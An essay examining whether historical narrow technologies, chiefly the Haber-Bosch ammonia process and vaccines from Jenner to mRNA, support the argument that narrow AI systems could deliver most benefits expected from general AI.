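# Historical transformative technologies built from narrow capabilities

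## The argument that specific inventions changed the world

Several of the technologies that most changed human life each did one specific thing. Ammonia plants combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which farmers use as fertilizer. A vaccine prevents one disease or a few. A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. The short-stemmed wheats and rices of the Green Revolution, which spread through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s, turned fertilizer and water into more grain. Billions of people live differently because of these inventions, even though none of them can do what the others do.

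Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) discuss this history because it bears on what companies should build. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a definition that he and some thirty other researchers signed. Other people prefer narrow AI systems, which engineers build for one task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting the structures of proteins. They reason that if ammonia and vaccines could do so much, perhaps AI need not be general either. The dispute has become more important because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to deliver many decades of technological progress within about ten years.

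A narrow technology here means a product or process that does one specific thing. A general problem-solver is a person, group or machine that can take on new kinds of problems across many fields.

### The argument in steps

1. The largest improvements in human life came from specific technologies, such as synthetic fertilizer, vaccines and electronics.
2. None of these technologies was a general problem-solver.
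3. So a technology can transform human life without being a general problem-solver.
4. Narrow AI systems are specific technologies too, and people have built only a few of the useful ones.
5. So narrow AI systems may be enough for most of the benefits that people expect from AGI.

The argument needs only some of the largest improvements to have come from specific technologies, so it survives the objection to step 1 that others came from schools, sewers or better government. Step 2 is plainly true, and step 3 follows. Steps 3 and 4 together show that a narrow AI system could be transformative in the way that a vaccine could, but not that narrow AI systems would be enough. That would require a further premise, that narrow systems would also be good at whatever it takes to invent the next vaccine or transistor, and the list of famous inventions does not supply it.

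### Who argues this way

The German writer Karl von Wendt follows these steps most closely in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023). He argues that all technical advances so far have served fairly narrow purposes. A car cannot fly, and a plane is impractical for a trip to the supermarket. Even electricity, which has uses almost everywhere, depends on many specialized devices to generate, distribute and use it. Yet these advances produced a world that would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. Von Wendt sees no sign that specialized technology is near its limit, and he writes that "the same is true for specialized AI". He expects specialized AI to bring self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases, and he considers AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, more valuable to humanity than language models.

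Von Wendt concedes that a self-improving AGI would outdo any network of narrow systems, and that building all those separate systems might cost more than building the one AGI. But he argues that nobody could control such an AGI, so its extra value is out of reach. In a later post, *A song for a better future with AI*, he writes that specialized tools can help people achieve almost everything they could achieve with AGI, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that AGI would outdo them.

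In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants to stop the building of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He calls the remaining systems tool AI, meaning AI that people can keep under control, and claims in the chapter *Engineering the future* that it can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". Tool AI includes narrow systems, but also clever general systems that only answer questions and general systems at human but not superhuman level. His claim therefore does not support the view that narrow AI is enough.

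His reasons are also less historical than von Wendt's. He observes that some of the most capable AI systems are already narrow, and that they outperform people at recognizing speech, making scientific predictions or playing games. Giving such tools to biologists and chemists, he argues, will speed up medicine. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way and that this is a real drawback. He accepts it because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do so safely, but may lose everything if they rush. He adds that "almost everyone" would still get the rewards. This seems hasty, because those who die of a curable disease during the delay would get nothing, and there would be a great many of them if it lasted decades. Waiting may still be right, but that depends on how large the danger is, which we can't determine from how powerful narrow tools are.

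Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, makes a similar promise in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and bring almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis. He says it solved 85% of the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while doctors solve about 20% at best. MAI-DxO is an awkward example of narrow AI, though, because it is an orchestrator that applies general language models to the narrow task of diagnosis.

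Marcus makes the same recommendation for a different reason. He thinks AGI could change the world but is the wrong goal for now, because large language models make things up. He would have companies build specialized tools for particular problems, and he points to Waymo, which runs driverless cars, and Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold. If general systems became reliable, his argument would lose its force, but the historical argument would not.

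In *AI vs Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026), a physician at the Future of Life Institute, challenges companies' promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. In an interview for the institute's podcast, *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Marcus agrees with much of this in *F Cancer*. If Javorsky is right, AGI would add less than its builders say, which strengthens the case for narrow AI. But narrow AI would face the same poor data and incentives, so her argument lowers expectations of both.

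The main objection to the argument is that people, who are general problem-solvers, invented every technology in step 1. The record therefore shows how much good a narrow product can do once somebody has it, but not whether a narrow machine could have invented it.

Suleyman's own claims lend support to this objection. He credits "our intelligence" with more than doubling life expectancy, from 30 to 75, over the last 250 years, and with feeding and housing a population that grew from one billion to eight. *The future will be weirder than that*, a forum essay, argues that AGI would replace human labour and judgement as well as speed up technology. On that view, AGI belongs with the people who made ammonia and transistors possible, rather than with the inventions themselves. Aguirre can answer that those people are still here and that the world already has nuclear physicists.

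### The product, the search and the inventor

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "narrow", which can describe a product, the search method that led to it, or the inventor.

A tin opener is a very narrow product. The search for its design may have been narrow too, with somebody trying one blade after another on the same kind of tin and keeping the shape that cut best. But the inventor needed broader abilities. She had to notice that people were opening tins with hammers and chisels, decide that the problem was worth her time, apply what she knew about knives and levers, and judge when the tin opener was good enough to sell.

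A tin opener is a narrow device that solves the problem of closed tins only in the sense that it opens them. Working out how to open them was a separate job, which the tin opener didn't do. Arguing from the tin opener that a narrow device could solve the next problem of this sort confuses these two meanings of "solve", because the example doesn't show that a narrow device can work out a solution.

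It is easy to confuse the same two kinds of claim when discussing larger inventions. "Synthetic ammonia was narrow and changed farming" is about a product, while "A narrow AI system could give us the next synthetic ammonia" is about a search or an inventor. Von Wendt moves from one kind of claim to the other without distinguishing them. His examples of cars and planes are products, but he expects narrow AI systems, working with each other and with people, to manage "inventing new technologies and advancing science".

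Search methods deserve more attention than they usually get, because a narrow AI system seems most likely to fit there. A search method can be limited to one subject and still produce one invention after another. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied how hybrid corn spread among American farmers. He called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use the method to produce better corn for one locality after another, though it was of no use to anyone designing a radio. Similarly, an AI system that predicts protein structures can contribute to many discoveries within its subject, while people choose the question and develop something from the answer.

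### General-purpose technologies and levels of change

A second confusion is between a general problem-solver and a general-purpose technology. The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the same 1995 paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg in the *Journal of Econometrics*. Such a technology has three properties: most sectors of the economy use it, it keeps getting better and cheaper, and it prompts further invention among its users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third property innovational complementarity, meaning that progress in the technology raises the return on research in the industries that use it, and vice versa.

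Once banks had mainframe computers, for example, they wrote software to process transactions and changed their procedures to suit. Better computers made more such software worth writing, and more software enlarged the market for computers, which gave their makers more reason to improve them. But neither side collects the full benefit of its own work, because part of that benefit goes to the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that when the two sides deal with each other only as buyer and seller, both innovate "too little, too late".

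None of this requires a technology that solves problems in general. In their account, the steam engine and the electric motor perform a single generic function, continuous rotary motion, and electronic circuits perform another, binary logic. It was far from obvious beforehand that people would use these functions almost everywhere. Sewing did not look like a job for rotary motion, and few people thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. A technology such as the transistor can thus perform one narrow function and still be widely used.

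Economists sometimes call AI a general-purpose technology, as *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) does. The label doesn't settle the dispute about narrow AI, because it could describe either one general system used in every sector or thousands of narrow systems that engineers build with the same methods.

A technology can also transform one part of life without being general-purpose. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) give the example of nuclear weapons, which permanently changed warfare and relations between great powers but have few other uses. They call a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are). They use these two dimensions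 to define three levels of transformative AI, each with a historical counterpart.

| Level | Practically irreversible change that is ... | Historical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | mainly within one domain or sector | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative | broad enough to reach most important aspects of life, often with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
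| Radically transformative | equally broad, and extreme enough to alter measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume, for practical reasons, that breadth and extremity rise together, though they allow that there may be exceptions. Vaccines seem to be one. They belong to a single sector, medicine, but have had a large effect on how long people live, which is a basic measure of well-being. The argument from specific inventions relies on technologies of this kind, and the scheme's table has no row for them.

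The bottom row is a harder problem for the argument, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology ever brought about change on that scale by itself. They attribute such change to clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other social changes. They also write that steam power and the domestication of plants at least started the two revolutions, which gives the argument a little support. By this standard, nobody should expect one narrow AI system to match the industrial revolution, though a large collection of them might. They suggest that many separate AI services, which together could do most economically relevant tasks, might have radical effects even if no single system reached human level.

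### Five questions for each case

Whether a past invention supports the argument depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What exactly was narrow? The product usually was. The search and the inventor need separate answers, and a case in which only the product was narrow supports step 3 and nothing beyond it.

2. Who chose the problem and judged the results? Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that AI models succeed because people hand them well-structured problems, a design and training data, which leaves the model only simple computations. His verdict on what AI models can do dates from early 2025 and may not last, but one can ask about the same division of labour in any period. Von Wendt agrees that narrow AI mostly works with people who set the problem and apply the result. He counts this as a point in its favour, since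 controlling the AI then comes down to controlling the people. For the objector, the same fact is the reason why narrow AI is not enough.

3. How long were the invention lag and the diffusion lag? The invention lag runs from the time when people knew the need and the main idea to the first practical version. The diffusion lag runs from that version to wide use. Faster thinking might shorten the first a great deal and the second hardly at all. According to *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on the economic effects of AI, electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread.

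4. Which complements did it need? A complement is anything else that had to exist before the technology could have its effect, such as the banks' software in the case of the mainframe. Some complements also fix the order of events. The transistor, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg remark, could not have come before electricity.

5. What would have happened without it? The answer is a counterfactual, an estimate of how things would have gone given the alternatives that people had or would soon have found. It is the hardest of the five to settle. Even for the steam engine, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report, scholars do not agree on how much was due to that one machine. If a close substitute was at hand, the invention is weak evidence for step 1, however many people came to use it.

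## Synthetic ammonia and nitrogen fertilizer

Nitrogen makes up about four-fifths of the air, but most plants cannot use it in that form because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are very tightly bound. Plants need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen already combined with another element, as in ammonia. In 1913 the German chemical company BASF began making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen on a large scale. Most synthetic nitrogen fertilizer still comes from this method, called the Haber-Bosch process after the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.

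### The need for fixed nitrogen

For much of the nineteenth century, Europe imported fixed nitrogen from the west coast of South America, at first as guano, the droppings of seabirds. When the best guano ran out, around 1880, farmers turned to sodium nitrate, known as Chilean saltpetre, from the Atacama Desert. Exports from the two main nitrate regions rose from 226,090 tons in 1880 to 1,065,277 tons in 1890 (Travis, 2015, *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*). Until 1914, Chile supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer. Explosives makers needed the same nitrate to make nitric acid.

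In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world's wheat supply would fail once the nitrate deposits ran out, unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. Some listeners thought he was exaggerating. Estimates of how long the deposits would last ranged from twenty to fifty years, and the nitrate industry claimed more than a century. But Germany had a reason to look for a substitute however long they lasted, because its farms depended on nitrate that came from far away and was controlled by commercial monopolies.

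### How the reaction works

The reaction is short to write down:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia while ammonia breaks up again, until the two rates are equal and the amount of ammonia stops changing. Chemists call this equilibrium. Making ammonia requires shifting the equilibrium towards ammonia and reaching it quickly.

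Pressure shifts the balance. Four volumes of gas on the left become two on the right, and a mixture under pressure moves towards the side that takes up less room. The size of the effect follows from the law of equilibrium, in which p stands for the pressure of each gas and K is a constant at any given temperature:

p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) × p(H₂)³) = K

When ammonia makes up only a small part of the mixture, its share rises roughly in proportion to the total pressure. Haber calculated a share of 8% at 600 °C and 200 atmospheres. Applying the equilibrium formula to his figure gives about 0.05% at ordinary pressure, which is too little for industrial production.

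Choosing a temperature is harder. The reaction gives off heat, so cooling the mixture favours ammonia over the separate gases, but at low temperatures the gases react too slowly for practical use. Heating the mixture speeds up the reaction but lowers the yield.

A catalyst eases this conflict by speeding up the reaction without becoming part of the product or shifting the equilibrium. It lets the gases react fast enough at 500 or 600 °C, where there is still some ammonia to collect, instead of at much higher temperatures, where there is almost none.

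Even with a good catalyst, only around 5% of the gas in Haber's apparatus became ammonia on each pass. The apparatus cooled the outgoing gas until the ammonia turned liquid, drew the liquid off, and pumped the remaining nitrogen and hydrogen back over the catalyst with fresh gas. At that rate, half of the original gas has become ammonia after about fourteen passes. The outgoing gas also warmed the incoming gas, which saved fuel.

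### From the bench to the factory

The French chemist Henry Le Chatelier saw before Haber that pressure and a catalyst might work. He patented the idea in 1901, but gave up after oxygen got into his gas mixture and the apparatus blew up. Haber had studied the reaction too, and took it up again after the chemist Walther Nernst attacked his results. Even then, he was not sure it was the best way to fix nitrogen. When BASF began to pay for his research in 1908, it signed two contracts with him, one of them for a method using electric arcs, which Travis says Haber still preferred.

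Haber's English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, developed much of the apparatus, including a valve that could control hot gas at high pressure. Haber and Le Rossignol tried manganese, iron, chromium and nickel as catalysts before finding in March 1909 that osmium, a very rare metal, worked best. They could get osmium because Haber advised an electric lamp company that had used it in filaments.

In July 1909 three men from BASF came to see the apparatus, which was less than a metre high. A bolt failed under the pressure, and Bosch, who could not wait, went home. His colleague Alwin Mittasch and a mechanic stayed until the next day and saw liquid ammonia appear. The apparatus ran for about five hours and produced two cubic centimetres a minute.

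BASF put Bosch in charge of scaling this process up to a factory. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) explains that his team first needed cheap hydrogen, an effective and durable catalyst, and a reactor that could withstand the process. The team worked on all three problems at once.

Hydrogen was the largest cost. Bosch's team examined every known way of making it, and each was too expensive or produced gas that was too impure. They settled on water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide that comes from passing steam over hot coke. At first they separated the hydrogen by cooling the mixture until the other gases turned liquid. Later they used a catalyst to make the carbon monoxide react with more steam, which yields carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. About 2% carbon monoxide remained, and because it ruins the iron catalyst, they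 washed it out with a copper solution.

BASF built two reactors from thick steel tubes, heated them from outside, and ran gas through them at high pressure, inside a reinforced concrete chamber in case they exploded. Each burst after eighty hours. Bosch suspected nitrogen, which chemists knew could form a brittle compound with iron, but analysis found none in the damaged steel. He then examined the structure of the metal under a microscope, a test that chemical engineers rarely used at the time and that he knew only because he had started out as a metallurgist. The cause was hydrogen, which had entered the steel and combined with the carbon that made it strong. This formed methane, which cracked the metal from within.

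At first, the team could find no material that solved the problem. Bosch solved it by using a thin lining of soft steel to keep the gas in and a thick outer jacket to withstand the pressure, instead of relying on one wall for both. Some hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but it escaped through small holes in the jacket before it could do any harm. The first reactor of this kind dates from March 1911. Its successors still cracked because heating from outside weakened their jackets, so the team heated them from inside by burning a little of the hydrogen.

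The factory opened at Oppau, near BASF's main works, in September 1913. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* puts its first-year output at 40 tons of ammonia a day, though other accounts give about 30.

### Mittasch's search for a catalyst

The search for a catalyst is the part of this history most like the work of a narrow AI system. Osmium worked in the laboratory but was impractical for industry, because the world had only a few kilograms of it and it turned into a vapour on contact with air. Traces of oxygen or water poisoned uranium, Haber's other good catalyst. Mittasch had to find a cheap catalyst that worked nearly as well and lasted.

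He chose which substances to test on the basis of two ideas. According to Beer's biography, *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the metal in the catalyst briefly forms a nitride, a compound of metal and nitrogen, on the way to ammonia. He also remembered from his work at BASF from 1904 to 1909, when he helped Bosch fix nitrogen using nitrides and cyanides, that nitrides form best when certain stable oxides are present. If both ideas were right, a metal mixed with a suitable oxide should work better than the metal alone. This gave him a reason to test mixtures, while chemists had mostly looked among pure elements. It also made iron worth testing again, although Haber had already tried it and found it poor. Travis adds that Bosch favoured iron for a separate reason, the complexity of the light it gives off when heated.

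Mittasch's colleague George Stern then designed a small test reactor that held two grams of catalyst in a cartridge. Travis writes that BASF built 30 of them, while Bosch says that 24 ran day and night for years. Both can be true if the other six were spares or ran only some of the time.

The number of catalysts tested is harder to establish because people have counted different things. Travis reports more than 6,500 tests on 2,500 mixtures before BASF had its iron catalyst. The number of tests had reached 20,000 by 1922, and Bosch too speaks of 20,000 "separate examinations", though popular accounts sometimes give this figure as the number of substances. About two-thirds of the testing therefore came after BASF had a usable catalyst, and went into improving it. The winning mixture was iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides, additions that chemists call promoters.

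The hypothesis saved a great deal of work. Fifty candidate elements would give 19,600 different mixtures of three, even before varying the proportions, and Mittasch's team tested 2,500 mixtures in all. A useful guess and a quick, honest test were enough for the team to succeed, although nobody could check his main assumption for more than a century. Stockholm University's *The Reaction Mechanism for Catalytic Ammonia Production Experimentally Determined* (2024) explains that chemists had no way to examine the catalyst's surface under real working conditions, so they could not settle whether the iron was metallic or a nitride. Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) still treats how the promoters work as a research question.

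The search for an ammonia catalyst is encouraging for narrow AI because, once people had chosen the reaction, the test and the kind of mixture to try, much of the remaining work was repetitive. A program that predicted good catalysts could have spared BASF thousands of tests without needing any information about fertilizer or steel.

Finding the iron catalyst sooner would not have brought the factory much closer, though. BASF filed its first patent on mixed catalysts in January 1910, six months after the demonstration, but had no reactor that could survive the hydrogen until March 1911 and no factory until September 1913. The three lines of work ran side by side, so Bosch's tubes would still have burst even if the iron mixture had been found on the first day. A catalyst that worked at much lower temperatures might have helped with the tubes too, but the search did not find one. Unlike the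 catalyst search, the reactor problem could not have been solved by listing the possible answers in advance and testing them one by one, because Bosch's team suspected the wrong cause until he looked at the broken steel.

### What would have happened without it

By 1913 industry was already producing fixed nitrogen in other ways. Gas works and coke ovens recovered the ammonia that coal gives off when heated. In the cyanamide process, calcium carbide absorbed nitrogen in an electric furnace, and the product released ammonia in the soil. In the arc process, an electric arc combined nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and the product was used to make nitric acid or nitrate fertilizer. The outputs in the table come from Travis, except for Oppau's, which comes from heise online. The last column is an estimate based on the usual nitrogen content of each product.

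| Process | Output | Nitrogen per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal by-product | 367,587 tons of ammonium sulphate (Britain alone, 1910) | about 78,000 tons |
| Cyanamide | 220,000 tons of calcium cyanamide (world, by 1914) | about 40,000 tons |
| Electric arc | 71,000 tons of calcium nitrate (Norway, 1912) | about 10,000 tons |
| Haber-Bosch | 40 tons of ammonia a day (Oppau, first year) | about 12,000 tons |

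At first the new factory produced only about as much as the Norwegian arc furnaces and far less than the cyanamide industry. But its rivals had limits that Haber-Bosch did not share. By-product ammonia output could grow only as fast as the demand for gas and coke. The arc process used enormous amounts of electricity. BASF's arc furnace needed almost 67,000 kilowatt-hours for each ton of nitrogen, or about 240 megajoules per kilogram, so it made sense only beside a large waterfall. The Haber-Bosch process uses at least 32 megajoules per kilogram, according to *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues, 2008). That figure is for a mature industry, and the process used more energy in 1913, but the gap is very wide.

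Cyanamide was the strongest competitor to Haber-Bosch. It also needed cheap electricity, but its output grew from a few thousand tons in 1907 to 220,000 by 1914, and grew considerably more during the war. Without Haber-Bosch, farmers would probably have bought more cyanamide and paid more for it.

Somebody else might also have made the high-pressure method work, since Le Chatelier had the main idea before Haber did. But Travis reports that no other country could match the German achievement during the war, and that rivals were still struggling to develop their own versions until the mid-1920s. Those rivals had the advantage of knowing it could be done. This suggests that without Haber and Bosch, cheap synthetic ammonia would have arrived perhaps ten or twenty years later, though nobody can be confident of that figure.

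### How many people it feeds

Erisman and colleagues estimate that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. The geographer Vaclav Smil, whom they cite, put the share at about 40% at the end of the twentieth century. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that most estimates fall between 40% and 50%.

Such an estimate compares the number of people alive with the number that farms could have fed without the added nitrogen, which nobody can observe. Farmers also gained from machines, irrigation and better seed over the same period, and these gains are hard to separate from those due to fertilizer. Erisman and colleagues assume that, without additional nitrogen, all other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000.

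A rough calculation shows that their result depends heavily on that assumption. They estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If improvements other than nitrogen had raised the 1908 figure by 20%, the hectare would support about 2.3 people without the added nitrogen. Nitrogen would then account for 47% of the 2008 figure, close to their own result. If the other improvements had raised it by 40%, nitrogen's share would fall to 38%, and at 60% it would be 29%. Nitrogen fertilizer is hugely important under any of these assumptions, but the claim that it supports "half of humanity" is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

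The share was also much smaller in the first half of the century. Erisman and colleagues estimate that the share averaged 27% over the whole century, well below the figure for 2000. Most of the growth came after 1950, when farmers also began to plant Green Revolution wheat and rice, which could use heavy doses of fertilizer.

People often turn these shares into a number of lives saved. Stockholm University repeats a claim that the process saved around four billion people from starvation. Our World in Data more carefully says that several billion people would have died early or never been born. The second group must be large, because a population with less food would have grown more slowly from the start.

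The estimates also describe a world without synthetic nitrogen of any kind. Our World in Data doubts that other sources could have filled the gap. In western Europe in the late nineteenth century, peas and beans, which fix nitrogen with the help of bacteria, typically yielded less than half as much as staple cereals. Manure only returns nitrogen that came from the soil, and much of today's manure contains nitrogen that was once fertilizer. These are good arguments that the world needed a way to fix nitrogen industrially, but not that it needed the Haber-Bosch process, since the cyanamide and arc processes were already in use. The 48% therefore measures the contribution of synthetic nitrogen as a whole and is only an upper limit on the contribution of Haber and Bosch.

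### Explosives and pollution

Ammonia can also be made into nitric acid, which is used to make explosives. After the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate late in 1914, Bosch promised the German army that it would not run out of ammunition, as heise online recounts. Travis argues that other nitrogen processes mattered too, and calls the later, widespread belief that Haber's process had kept Germany in the war almost by itself a myth.

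Erisman and colleagues link the use of Haber-Bosch nitrogen to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. This probably overstates the role of the process, because the Allies fought the First World War largely with explosives made from Chilean nitrate, and people also die in wars from hunger, disease and other weapons. The process was involved in a great many deaths, but some of them might have happened without it, and the same difficulty applies to counting the lives it saved.

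The environmental damage is easier to measure. Farmers used about 100 million tons of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but people consumed only 17 million tons of it in crops, milk and meat. Some of the rest returned harmlessly to the air as nitrogen gas, but much of it ended up in rivers, coastal waters and the atmosphere. This nitrogen feeds algal blooms, crowds out wild plants that do best in poor soil, and adds to air pollution. Erisman and colleagues report that cereals' nitrogen-use efficiency also fell, from around 80% in 1960 to around 30% in 2000. BASF had not set out to solve any of these problems, and testing catalysts for ammonia output could not have revealed them.

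### Answers to the five questions

1. *What was narrow?* The product was, and so was the catalyst search once Mittasch had set it up. The inventors were not. The work called for physical chemistry, metallurgy, valve-making and a useful connection in the lamp trade.

2. *Who chose the problem and judged the results?* People did, throughout. They decided that a catalyst should be cheap and durable as well as fast, and when the tubes burst they decided what to investigate. This fits von Wendt's picture of narrow tools in human hands quite well. It gives no support to the idea that the tools could have managed without the people.

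3. *How long were the lags?* The invention lag was about twelve years, counting from Le Chatelier's patent, or four from Haber's demonstration. The diffusion lag was longer. Chile's share of the world's fertilizer took some three decades to fall from two-thirds to around 5%, and most of the effect on population came later still.

4. *Which complements did it need?* The factory needed cheap hydrogen from coal, strong steel, and compressors that could run for months without leaking. Bosch's team had to develop much of this equipment itself. Farmers needed money to buy the fertilizer, and crops that could make use of it.

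5. *What would have happened without it?* Probably dearer nitrogen for a decade or two, from cyanamide and other sources, and then a similar process from somebody else. Ammonia is strong evidence that a narrow product can change the world, and weaker evidence that the world depended on this particular invention.

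## Vaccines from smallpox to COVID-19

A vaccine prepares the immune system for a germ by exposing it to something harmless that resembles the germ or forms part of it. The smallpox vaccine began with a simple test by an English country doctor in 1796, but 184 years passed before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated. Researchers had worked on the methods behind the first COVID-19 vaccines for decades before the virus appeared, and then needed only eleven months to get from its genetic sequence to the first injections outside a trial.

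### Jenner's test

In the eighteenth century smallpox caused about a tenth of all deaths, according to the medical review *Edward Jenner*. Survivors became immune, and doctors used this in variolation, putting matter from a patient's sore under the skin of a healthy person, who usually had a mild case and was then immune. People in Africa, India and China probably did this long before Europeans did. But variolation gave people real smallpox, and a small though significant share died, as *Vaccines Through Centuries* notes.

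Dairy workers already believed that cowpox, a mild disease they caught from cows, protected them against smallpox. In 1768 the physician John Fewster found that a patient who did not react to variolation had previously had cowpox. Fewster reportedly urged colleagues at a medical society dinner to look into the connection, with the young Edward Jenner present. *Cowpox Viruses*, which tells this story, also names Benjamin Jesty and Peter Plett, who inoculated children with cowpox before Jenner did.

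Jenner added a proper test of whether cowpox protects against smallpox. On 14 May 1796 he inoculated an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, with cowpox. Six weeks later he tried to give the boy smallpox by variolation, and no infection followed. Somebody without immunity would normally have fallen ill, so this was good evidence that cowpox had protected Phipps, although it came from one child. The Royal Society declined to publish the result. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* recounts that Jenner then had to wait two years for new cases of cowpox before he could repeat the experiment. He published the results privately.

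*40 Years without Smallpox* points out that he did all this almost a century before anyone discovered viruses. Like Mittasch's iron catalyst, the vaccine worked long before scientists could explain why.

### Why eradication took until 1980

Many developed countries got rid of smallpox in the first half of the twentieth century. The Soviet Union did so by 1936, after making vaccination compulsory in 1919. Yet *40 Years without Smallpox* puts the century's death toll from the disease at 300 million, even though a vaccine had existed since 1796.

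Heat was one reason. Vaccine spoiled in the tropics, and many of the worst-affected countries had no cold storage, according to *Smallpox*, a history of the disease. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute developed a commercially practical way to freeze-dry the vaccine, which then survived for more than a month at 37 °C.

This did not lead quickly to eradication. WHO's member states adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it little money, and little happened for seven years. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), co-written by D. A. Henderson, who went on to lead the programme, explains why. WHO was already spending a fifth or more of its funds on eradicating malaria, that campaign was failing, and the organization's own director-general doubted that anyone could eradicate a disease. In 1966 the member states argued for three days before approving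 $2.4 million a year for smallpox, with 60 votes when 58 were needed.

When the intensified programme began in 1967, its staff had the vaccine tested and found that perhaps 80% or more of it was seriously substandard. Only a few of the 40 or so laboratories making smallpox vaccine used Collier's method. Henderson's team recruited experts to write a production manual and advise the laboratories, and UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines. Not all the vaccine met the standard until 1973.

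Vaccinators also needed a better tool. *Smallpox Eradication* describes the bifurcated needle, a modified sewing-machine needle that holds a drop of vaccine between its two prongs after being dipped in the bottle. It used a quarter of the normal dose, so the same supply could protect four times as many people. A new vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day, with a success rate above 95%.

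The original strategy was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in each country. Reaching 80% in India, which then had at least 550 million people, would still have left at least 110 million unprotected, enough for the virus to keep spreading. The programme therefore added surveillance and containment. Health workers reported cases every week, and a team went to each outbreak, vaccinated everyone nearby and looked for further cases. This requires far fewer vaccinations than covering a whole population, but it only works if the teams hear about outbreaks in time.

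In India, reports of smallpox passed through several offices, which delayed and sometimes altered them. So 130,000 health workers began searching villages, and eventually every house, in repeated ten-day sweeps. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months later. In Indonesia, searchers visited schools with a picture of a child with smallpox, because they had found that children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages.

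Henderson considers reliable vaccine and the new needle more important than surveillance and containment. He points out that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance. India's experience suggests that good vaccine was not enough everywhere, so the two views are compatible. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967 and in five in 1973, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977.

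The virus was also an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return later, and it could not lie dormant in a patient. Its rash was easy to recognize. A single dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection and left a mark that showed whether the vaccination had worked. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists most of these among the reasons eradication succeeded.

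Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed. The malaria campaign cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, roughly a hundred times the $24 million that WHO's members approved for ten years of work on smallpox, though smallpox also received other contributions. Yellow fever is the most useful comparison because it also had a good vaccine, but its virus lives in monkeys as well as people. When experts met in 1980 to choose the next disease to eradicate, Henderson told them he saw no suitable candidate, and he says the organizers of later meetings stopped inviting him.

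### Eleven months in 2020

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for one of a virus's proteins. The recipient's own cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains that manufacturers can start production as soon as they know the protein's genetic sequence. They do not need to grow the virus or even have a sample of it.

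The table follows the vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ends with the first use of any authorized mRNA vaccine. The trial dates come from *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* and *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of the virus and its treatments.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 January | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
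| Mid-January | Moderna and the NIH settle the sequence of the vaccine | A few |
| 16 March | Phase 1 trial begins | 66 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 trial begins, with 600 volunteers | 140 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 trial begins, with a planned 30,000 volunteers | 199 |
| 8 December | First COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial | 333 |
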